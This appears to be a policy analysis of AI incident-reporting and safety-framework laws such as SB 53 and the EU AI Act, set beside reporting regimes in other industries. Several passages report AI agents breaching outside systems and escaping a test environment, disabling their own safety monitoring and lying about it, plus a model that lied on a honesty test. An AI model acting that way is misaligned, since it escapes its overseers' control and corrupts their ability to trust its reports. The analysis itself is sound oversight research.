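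By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports. The office sent both companies formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, so the companies may contest the requests. SB 53 does not give Cal OES a comparable power to demand a follow-up report.

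### Where the information came from

The table lists the incidents in the order they happened, as far as the dates are known. Anthropic's three cases count as one because the company found and published them together.

| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | Public link to the developer | Report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters | September | Accounts conflict |
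| RubyGems | May | The victim noticed an attack; outside researchers identified OpenAI's agents | September | No formal report by mid-September |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Apparently OpenAI | September | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face | July | The victim; OpenAI identified its own agents five days later | July | Yes |
| Unreleased OpenAI model that posted to GitHub | Disclosed in July | OpenAI | July | Not known |
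| Claude's access to three organisations | Disclosed in July | Anthropic | July | Not known |
| Meta incident | Disclosed by August | Meta | By August | Not known |

Developers voluntarily disclosed four of the seven incidents, including the Medicare breach, which OpenAI seems to have kept to itself for about three months. A victim revealed one. Outside researchers supplied the decisive information about the other two, with help from the press on the wiki incident. Legally required reports from developers did not bring any of the seven to public attention.

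Incident reports go to governments in confidence, so it is partly by design that they did not bring the incidents to public attention. A fairer test of the laws is whether governments learned of the incidents before the public did. According to Snow, California did not. The AI Office received a report on the Hugging Face attack, but by the time OpenAI identified itself, the victim had already told the police and the public.

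Voluntary disclosure was sometimes faster than the law would have required. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable in California and OpenAI had discovered its role on the day it publicly disclosed it, OpenAI would have had until 5 August to file. But companies were much slower when no victim had announced an attack. The four incidents that developers disclosed voluntarily all came out after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident, in which an unreleased model had left its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site. Guru testified that Anthropic searched its logs because of what had happened at OpenAI.

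OpenAI has since become more forthcoming. When it confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it said that the industry had no agreed standard for disclosing such events and promised to write one. It published its framework on 16 September, along with further cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that a month later the company had described 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so. This case comes closer to the deception category than anything known about Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI would still have to report it to California only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

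### Did the laws encourage companies to speak?

A law can bring information out even if no one files a mandatory report. A company that has to tell the AI Office about a breach may also publish it, to explain the event in its own words before someone leaks it. The American laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a false public denial riskier. OpenAI's behaviour changed while the laws were in force. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI in November 2025, and ten months later the company had one.

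The timing suggests that publicity prompted these disclosures more than the reporting rules did. OpenAI identified its agents only after Hugging Face went to the police, and it promised a framework on the day it confirmed a story that Reuters had already published. Anthropic and Meta came forward during weeks of heavy news coverage. The European Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August, midway through this period, so the threat of penalties may also have contributed. Seven incidents at three companies are too few to separate these influences, especially without a comparable group of developers that had no reporting duties.

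The incidents are also weak evidence of which companies are safest. Five of the seven involved OpenAI, but its agents may have been contained unusually poorly, or journalists and researchers may have looked harder at OpenAI after July. KQED pointed out at the time that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers does not mean that nothing similar has happened to them.

The public also cannot check how many reports governments have received, because neither Cal OES nor the AI Office has released a figure. The Commission's spokespeople have commented on particular incidents when journalists asked, and Snow avoided the question in August. Companies may have reported other events that only they and a regulator know about. If so, the laws have revealed more than the known incidents suggest.

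California's first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027, may be the first official count of incidents. A low number could mean that few incidents met the definition, that developers failed to report some that did, or that 2026 was a safe year. In the worked example, a year in which narrow reports gave no warning lowered the estimated chance of danger only from 30 percent to about 26 percent. Legislators will already know about the Hugging Face incident, so a summary with no incidents should reassure them even less.

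## What have published safety frameworks and model reports revealed?

Developers have published some alarming findings about their models since January 2026. In February, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September, it rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI gave both ratings under a voluntary framework adopted before SB 53 took effect, so the law probably deserves little credit for them. The law's clearest effect so far has been to make some of the companies' promises legally binding.

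### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic's voluntary safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both companies have since written another document for regulators.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, because it sorts risks into tiers without committing the company to particular safeguards for each. Anthropic's binding commitments are therefore vaguer than its voluntary ones. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's central promise, to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and wants stricter rules.

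OpenAI published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 and describes it as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". The framework includes both "systemic risk", the European term, and "critical safety incident", the Californian one, so the company apparently wrote one document for both sets of rules.

Outsiders cannot always tell which companies have to publish a framework. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies may well have passed the computing threshold without saying so. In Europe, companies submit their full Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so researchers can judge only what companies choose or are required to publish.

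Most studies of safety frameworks score them at a single moment. According to Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, the most thorough is by Stelling and colleagues, who rate twelve companies against 65 criteria. Zhu also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models and found that transparency declined after an initial improvement. If voluntary disclosure was getting worse, comparing a legal minimum with the companies' best years would understate the value of that minimum.

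### Changes that companies did not announce

To study how companies revise their frameworks, Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and compared old and new versions across twelve revisions by seven of them. Zhu traced 710 commitments and counted a change as material if, for example, it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation of the revision would learn about it.

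Companies explained eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. Readers could not have identified 64 percent of these changes from the explanations. In about half of those cases, the company mentioned the general subject but not what had changed, and in the rest it did not mention the subject at all. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

Of the existing commitments that changed, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting these, the weakened ones make up slightly less than half of all the changes. In their explanations of the changes, companies did not identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

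Some of the changes were important. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of its threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research. It removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. It replaced the promise with a clause that leaves third-party testing to its discretion, and left this out of its twelve-item list of changes.

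The table shows the eight revisions with explanations and xAI's most recent one.

| Revision | Before or after SB 53 took effect | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Not identifiable from the company's explanation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Before | 79 | 47 | 56% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Before | 42 | 30 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Before | 32 | 17 | 75% |
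| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | After | 86 | 56 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | After | 27 | 6 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | After | 81 | 11 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | After | 21 | 9 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | After | 24 | 11 | 71% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | After | 44 | 24 | No explanation |

Explanations did not improve after SB 53 took effect. Readers could not have identified 60 percent of the changes in the three earlier revisions, compared with 67 percent in the five later ones. This is weak evidence about the law, because the two groups contain different companies and SB 53 may not cover all of them. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and Anthropic's explanations got worse while Google DeepMind's got better.

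SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list everything it changed. The EU Code asks for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, but a company can write it in general terms. Zhu found that the most reliable explanation was a redline, a copy with every edit marked. In one of Anthropic's smaller revisions, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted two. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision. It has also withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework, the document that matters most under SB 53, so readers cannot check its list of changes to that framework.

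Zhu's percentages depend on some difficult judgments. Claude models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction and ran the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether an explanation was specific enough to count, although using different models moved the overall results by only a few points. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments reduces the unidentifiable share from 64 to 49 percent. Zhu also did not compare the companies with other industries, so they may be no worse at this than banks or drug manufacturers.

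### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It first said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework required these extra safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it was clear. On OpenAI's reading, its legal duty depended on a kind of autonomy for which it acknowledged having no definitive test. It relied instead on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts.

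The second dispute, in September 2026, is more straightforward. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give it a tier from one to three for each. Nolan and Forlini found no tiers in the reports on the three major releases that followed: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

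OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. This is a serious omission for GPT-5.6, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach.

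OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 would still require its model reports to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework. If it never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken a promise in the document it wrote to satisfy the law.

Google has faced similar complaints. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that Google first pointed to its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had done further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

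### Enforcing a published promise

SB 53 gives these disputes legal consequences they would not have had in 2025. That August, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. No US state law then required a developer to follow its own framework. If a large developer did the same now, California could seek a fine even if the company had made no new public statement.

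The state has not said whether it will act on the Midas Project's complaints. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

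California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public", according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These laws could lead to a stronger remedy than SB 53, which provides for fines of at most $1 million per violation, because the suit asks the court to order changes at OpenAI as well as impose penalties.

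The complaint relies on comparing OpenAI's promises with its conduct. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading and that the company failed to follow its own policies. To win on this point, the state will have to show that OpenAI misled people. Under SB 53, it would need to show only that a large developer had not followed its framework, which should be easier when the promise is specific.

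The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, OpenAI had publicly described 19 cases of agents misbehaving. The two figures may not count the same kinds of events, but the state apparently learned the larger figure by investigating. OpenAI's model reports had not included a rating for loss of control. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

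### When silence reveals bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that companies may reveal almost everything, including unfavourable facts, without a law requiring it, as long as others can check what they disclose and notice what they leave out.

Suppose five companies have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each company knows its own score and can prove it. If nobody publishes, customers will assume each model has the average score of 50. The company with 90 can do better by publishing. The other four then average 40, so the companies with 70 and 50 publish too. The remaining two average 20, so the company with 30 publishes as well. Customers can now work out that the silent company has the worst model.

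This reasoning fails if customers cannot check the scores, because the company that scored 10 can claim 90. It also fails if customers do not know whether a company has run the test, since a company that publishes nothing may have no result to publish. Finally, it fails if customers do not care about the result. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, so a customer might keep buying a model that was risky for other people.

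SB 53 helps with the second problem. It required OpenAI to publish a framework, which listed four risks, so the Midas Project could see that a rating for loss of control was missing. Without the framework, readers would have had less reason to expect that rating.

Disclosure helps less with checking companies' claims. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that outsiders often cannot verify a company's description of its training data by examining the finished model. They cannot tell, for example, whether people consented to the use of their data. Researchers can repeat some safety tests on a released model, but they cannot check what a company does with an unreleased one or how closely it monitors its AI agents.

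### The incentive not to test

Requiring companies to disclose whatever they find can discourage them from investigating risks. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2012) compared voluntary and mandatory disclosure of product risks. If companies already have the information, mandatory disclosure is better because buyers see it. But companies may investigate more under a voluntary rule because they can withhold bad results.

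Suppose a safety study costs a company $1 million. It has an 80 percent chance of a good result, which would be worth $5 million in reputation, and a 20 percent chance of a bad result, which would cost $50 million if the company had to reveal it. With voluntary disclosure, the company can withhold a bad result, so it gains $3 million on average and does the study. With mandatory disclosure, it would lose $7 million on average, so it doesn't. The public then learns nothing, and neither does the company, which might have fixed any problem the study found. This example assumes that outsiders don't know whether the company did the study. If they knew it had, they would treat silence as bad news.

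SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make. Because the summaries are confidential, a bad one would damage the company's reputation less than a bad public report would, but it could still attract the Attorney General's attention.

The duty to follow a published framework partly corrects this. If a company has promised to test every model before using it internally, it breaks the law by skipping the test. But in the example, a $1 million fine would be smaller than the expected loss of $7 million, and breaking a vague promise might not lead to a fine at all. The EU's rules address the problem more directly by requiring providers to evaluate their models, whatever the result might be.

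There is some evidence that companies feel this kind of pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports. Finding a dangerous ability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure came from a voluntary promise to act on test results, not from a disclosure law, but in both cases unfavorable findings hurt the company.

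Polinsky and Shavell found that the two disclosure rules have the same effect under strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm it causes even if it was careful. The company therefore gains nothing by hiding a risk.

### Fryer's objection

The economist Roland Fryer argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2026 that regulators cannot see how risky each AI company is, and that laws such as New York's RAISE Act do little to change this. If every company has to file the same documents, safe and risky companies will both file them, and the paperwork will not help a regulator tell the companies apart.

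Fryer would let each company choose between two sets of rules. It could open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter regulation, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability for any harm. If the penalties are right, a company's choice will reveal what kind of company it is.

For example, suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, and a safe company has a 1 percent chance of causing one while a risky company has a 10 percent chance. Under strict liability, the safe company would expect to pay $10 million and the risky company $100 million. Alternatively, a company can choose a $5 million audit, which has an 80 percent chance of exposing a risky company, which would then pay a $200 million penalty. The safe company chooses the audit because it costs $5 million less than liability. The risky company would expect to lose $165 million under the audit, so it chooses liability.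 A rule that made both companies spend $5 million on similar documents would not have revealed which one was risky.

This scheme might not work for the largest risks, because a catastrophe could easily cost more than a developer is worth. Suppose a company could pay only $300 million before going bankrupt. The safe company would then expect to pay $3 million under strict liability, which is less than the cost of the audit, so both companies would choose liability and the regulator would learn nothing. Companies may also not know how risky they are. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

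Defenders of SB 53 can reply that its rules are less uniform than Fryer suggests, because each company writes its own framework. A safe company could therefore stand out by making strict promises that a risky one could not keep. But SB 53 does not reward this. A company that promises more takes on a greater risk of being fined, while Fryer's scheme would give it lighter rules in return. As one would expect without such a reward, Anthropic kept its most detailed promises out of its legal document.

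A better reply is that verification makes it harder for a risky company to look safe. Illinois will have yearly audits from 2028, but in California much of the checking depends on employees. SB 53's whistleblower rules mainly cover safety staff, but LawAI explains that the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to the government. An engineer who knows that their company has published a materially false claim about catastrophic risk can therefore report it to the government with legal protection.

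Whether this is enough depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, although the employee can also sue. Contractors and outside evaluators often test the models, but the act does not protect them. A false claim with a 50 percent chance of leading to the maximum fine of $1 million would cost a company $500,000 on average. A company would probably accept that risk to avoid months of delay to a major model, unless it also feared for its reputation or expected a larger lawsuit.

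### Evidence that a disclosure changed someone's mind

A published report has option value only if it could change what a policymaker does. Officials often quote reports that support what they already believe. For example, Scott Wiener criticized SB 1047's opponents after the Hugging Face breach, but he wrote that bill, so his criticism isn't evidence that he changed his mind.

Better evidence would be a legislator who had opposed mandatory testing but voted to require a test after reading in the model reports that several companies had skipped it. A change in the other direction should count equally. If a legislator withdrew a bill on biological weapons because the reports showed that every developer already had strong safeguards, disclosure would have prevented an unnecessary rule.

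It would also matter whether the law had produced the information. If legislators widened the definition of a reportable incident because OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, most of the credit would belong to the Attorney General's investigation, since that number apparently did not come from a published framework or model report.

The California Department of Technology's recommendations, due on 1 January 2027, will be an early test of whether published frameworks and model reports influence policy advice. They will have done so if the department cites a particular framework or report as its reason for proposing a change. If the department could have written the same recommendations from news stories, the documents probably added little. Legislators could make the documents' influence easier to judge by saying now what information in next year's reports would change their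 position.

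## Did reporting lead to rules in other industries?

AI reporting laws are too new to show whether legislators will use what they learn, but governments have decades of experience with similar requirements in other industries. In the United States, yearly reports on toxic chemicals helped bring about a strict new law within about four years. Reports of crashes involving automated vehicles led to recalls fairly quickly, but after five years the US still had no rule on how well these vehicles must drive. Voluntary schemes for nanomaterials attracted so few reports that governments learned little from them.

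### Crash reports from automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The agency had no standard for how such vehicles should behave in traffic, and few timely sources of information about their crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report a crash if its automated driving system was in use within the previous 30 seconds and the crash caused certain injuries or damage. The threshold is higher for driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need an attentive human driver. For these, a company must report a crash only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

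In June 2022, NHTSA published the first figures, which covered roughly ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving more fully automated systems.

A few reports can be enough to start an investigation. NHTSA opened one into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two reports of its vehicles braking so suddenly that motorcyclists ran into them. Fortune (2024) reported in May that investigations of several companies relied heavily on data from the order.

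That month NHTSA also began investigating Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, because of 22 reports of crashes and possible traffic violations. Some of the cars had driven into gates and chains. Well under a year later, in late 2024, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after at least 16 such low-speed collisions, according to Government Technology's *After Minor Barrier Crashes, Waymo Recalled 1,200 Robotaxis* (2025). By the time NHTSA closed the case in 2025, it had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

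Rules have taken much longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) counts one final rule on automated vehicles and ten unfinished ones. The final rule, from 2022, adapted crash-protection standards to vehicles without driver controls, and NHTSA had started work on it before the reporting order. A 2020 proposal for a general safety framework was still under review in March 2026.

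In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would develop tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. That could be seven and a half years after the crash-reporting order. Morrison was responding to a series of well-publicised mishaps, so the crash reports may be only part of the reason for the tests.

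The order did not cover some of those mishaps. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. The car hit nobody, so Waymo did not have to report the incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of it from the media. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

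Waymo's crash reports also did not include cases of its cars entering construction zones, which NHTSA found in public sources during its 2024 investigation. Two years later, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. California's AI law has the same weakness, since most of its incident categories require someone to have been hurt.

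Companies have also filed late or incomplete reports. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and the company left the dragging out of its first reports. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. NHTSA could catch the omission because there was video of the crash and city officials were also asking questions.

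### The missing mileage

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how many miles those vehicles travel. Suppose one company has 50 crashes over 10 million miles and a smaller rival has 20 crashes over 1 million miles. The rival's crash rate is four times as high, but without the mileage, a regulator cannot tell which company is safer or whether either is improving.

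The counts also depend on how many of its crashes each company learns about. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in the first figures. It had a large fleet, and its cars sent data back to the company automatically, while some other carmakers heard about a crash only if the owner complained. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone.

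California's AI incident form has no question about how many agents a developer runs or for how long. A developer that monitors its agents closely could therefore file more reports than a careless competitor and look more dangerous.

The order is still in force, but a 2025 amendment weakened it by giving companies five days instead of one to report the most severe crashes and setting a minimum amount of property damage for reporting minor ones. There had been speculation that the new administration would repeal the order (Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*). NHTSA has said it will turn the order into a permanent regulation (Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*), but in March 2026 it was still drafting the proposal.

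### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which had a smaller leak at one of its West Virginia plants in 1985. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that required factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released every year. The requirement applied to factories that had at least ten employees and handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical, eventually 25,000 pounds for most manufacturing. The law also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish the reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory, but it did not limit the releases.

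About 20,000 factories reported on some 300 chemicals. The totals surprised many people, including executives at the reporting companies. Factories had released about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in a year. Since 1970, the EPA had set standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants. In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to list 189 hazardous air pollutants and ordered the EPA to write standards for the industries that emitted them.

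This is probably the best example of a reporting law helping a government regulate later, as such laws are supposed to do. The new law came four years after the reporting law and less than two years after the first national figures, which the new law's supporters in Congress used to argue for it. But Congress had been trying to rewrite the Clean Air Act for most of the 1980s, and President George H. W. Bush had made a new version a priority. The inventory gave legislators a striking number to support a bill they were already working on.

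Publication also put pressure on the companies. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA first released the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over the following decade, but researchers disagree about how much of the decrease was real. Factories usually estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a company can report less pollution by changing its estimation method. For *Phantom Reductions* (1990), the National Wildlife Federation asked factories about some of the largest early decreases and traced much of the change to new reporting rules, new estimation methods and lower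 production. Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller (1998) found that some factories had reclassified their recycling so that they no longer had to count it as waste.

Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. For several chemicals, the monitors did not show declines as large as those the companies reported. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the companies' figures also suggested that some figures were inaccurate.

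Disclosure does not account for all of the real part of the decline. The 1990 amendments, an international phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer and a separate voluntary programme were also reducing emissions in the same period. The dispute is relevant to AI because legislators will be tempted to read a fall in reported incidents as progress, and California would have no equivalent of the air monitors to check whether the fall was real.

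### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

Congress used a spending law at the end of 2007 to order the EPA to collect greenhouse gas reports, and the EPA issued the reporting rule in 2009. Industrial sites generally have to report if they emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or the equivalent in other gases, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026). About 8,200 large emitters file each year.

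The reports did not start federal climate regulation. In December 2009, before any site had filed a report, the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The clearest use of the data came in 2022, 13 years after the reporting rule, when Congress imposed a charge on oil and gas companies for excess methane, based on the emissions they reported.

By then there was good evidence that the official figures were too low. Ramón Alvarez and colleagues (2018) had estimated in *Science* that the American oil and gas industry leaked about 60 percent more methane than the EPA's inventory showed. Congress therefore told the EPA to improve the methane reports, and the agency revised its methods in 2024. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) cites an industry consultant's prediction that some companies' reported emissions would rise four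 to ten times. So for more than a decade, a mandatory programme with thousands of reports had missed a large part of the emissions it was supposed to measure.

After the change of government in 2025, Congress postponed the methane charge until 2034. That September, the EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 categories of emitters (EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026)). It also proposed to suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. In the meantime, it moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to the end of October 2026, by which time it expected to have abolished the requirement (Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026)). The proposal was still pending in August 2026.

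The EPA also repealed substantive rules. In February 2026 it revoked the endangerment finding and the vehicle standards that depended on it, arguing that the Clean Air Act did not authorise them. In September it repealed most of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants because, according to EPA (2026), they were too costly and relied on technology that was not available at the necessary scale. Neither decision was based on the emissions companies had reported, which shows that a government can adopt rules and later repeal them for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

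Many oil and gas companies asked the EPA to keep the programme. Santarsiero obtained records showing that the industry was also pressing the agency to weaken the methane revisions. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, told Santarsiero that oil executives will always prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* estimates that many companies could save hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if reporting ended, but warns that without the data they might struggle with the EU's tariff on carbon-intensive imports.

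The programme shows that a reporting mandate can be easy to reverse in law even after 16 years. A future government could restore the requirement, but it could not measure past emissions that nobody recorded.

### Voluntary schemes for nanomaterials

Nanomaterials consist of particles so small that a familiar substance can behave differently. By the mid-2000s companies were putting them into sunscreen, clothing and electronics, but regulators did not know which materials were in use or how toxic they were. Before making rules, the British and American governments both decided to ask companies to report this information voluntarily.

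Britain ran its scheme from September 2006 to September 2008, inviting companies and researchers to report whatever they knew about the engineered nanomaterials they made or used. It received about a dozen submissions.

The EPA opened its own scheme in January 2008. By December, it had received information on 123 materials from 29 companies. In an interim report in January 2009, the EPA estimated that about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market were missing. Only four companies had agreed to take part in a more demanding stage, which involved developing new safety data, and the EPA concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

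Companies had little to gain by taking part. A submission took staff time, might expose trade secrets and could draw a regulator's attention to a product that nobody had questioned. A company that did not submit lost nothing, because customers did not know which companies had been asked or what they might have reported.

The EPA still used its existing powers over new chemicals to restrict some individual nanomaterials, including types of carbon nanotube. But it did not issue a general reporting requirement until January 2017, nine years after the voluntary scheme began, and even that rule required only information. France had run a compulsory yearly register since 2013.

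Regulators did learn from the voluntary schemes that companies would not volunteer the information, but this was an inefficient way to find out. Defenders of the AI laws can fairly point out that these laws make reporting compulsory. The laws more closely resemble the voluntary schemes for incidents below the legal threshold, where governments again depend on what companies choose to tell them.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

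In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, narrowly missing a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about the incident. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the US, set up a confidential reporting system in response. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the system in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report anything they think was unsafe. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

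The system has received more than two million reports, and in a busy year it receives about 100,000. NASA analysts look for patterns and send alerts to the FAA, airports and manufacturers. NASA cannot order changes, but those who receive an alert might correct a confusing chart or repaint a runway sign.

Aviation's near-miss reporting system, often held up as a model for AI, came after substantive rules. By 1976, when it began, the US already licensed pilots, certified aircraft and required operators to report accidents. Near-miss reports help the FAA and airlines find faults in an industry that already has detailed rules, and the FAA can use its existing powers to correct those faults.

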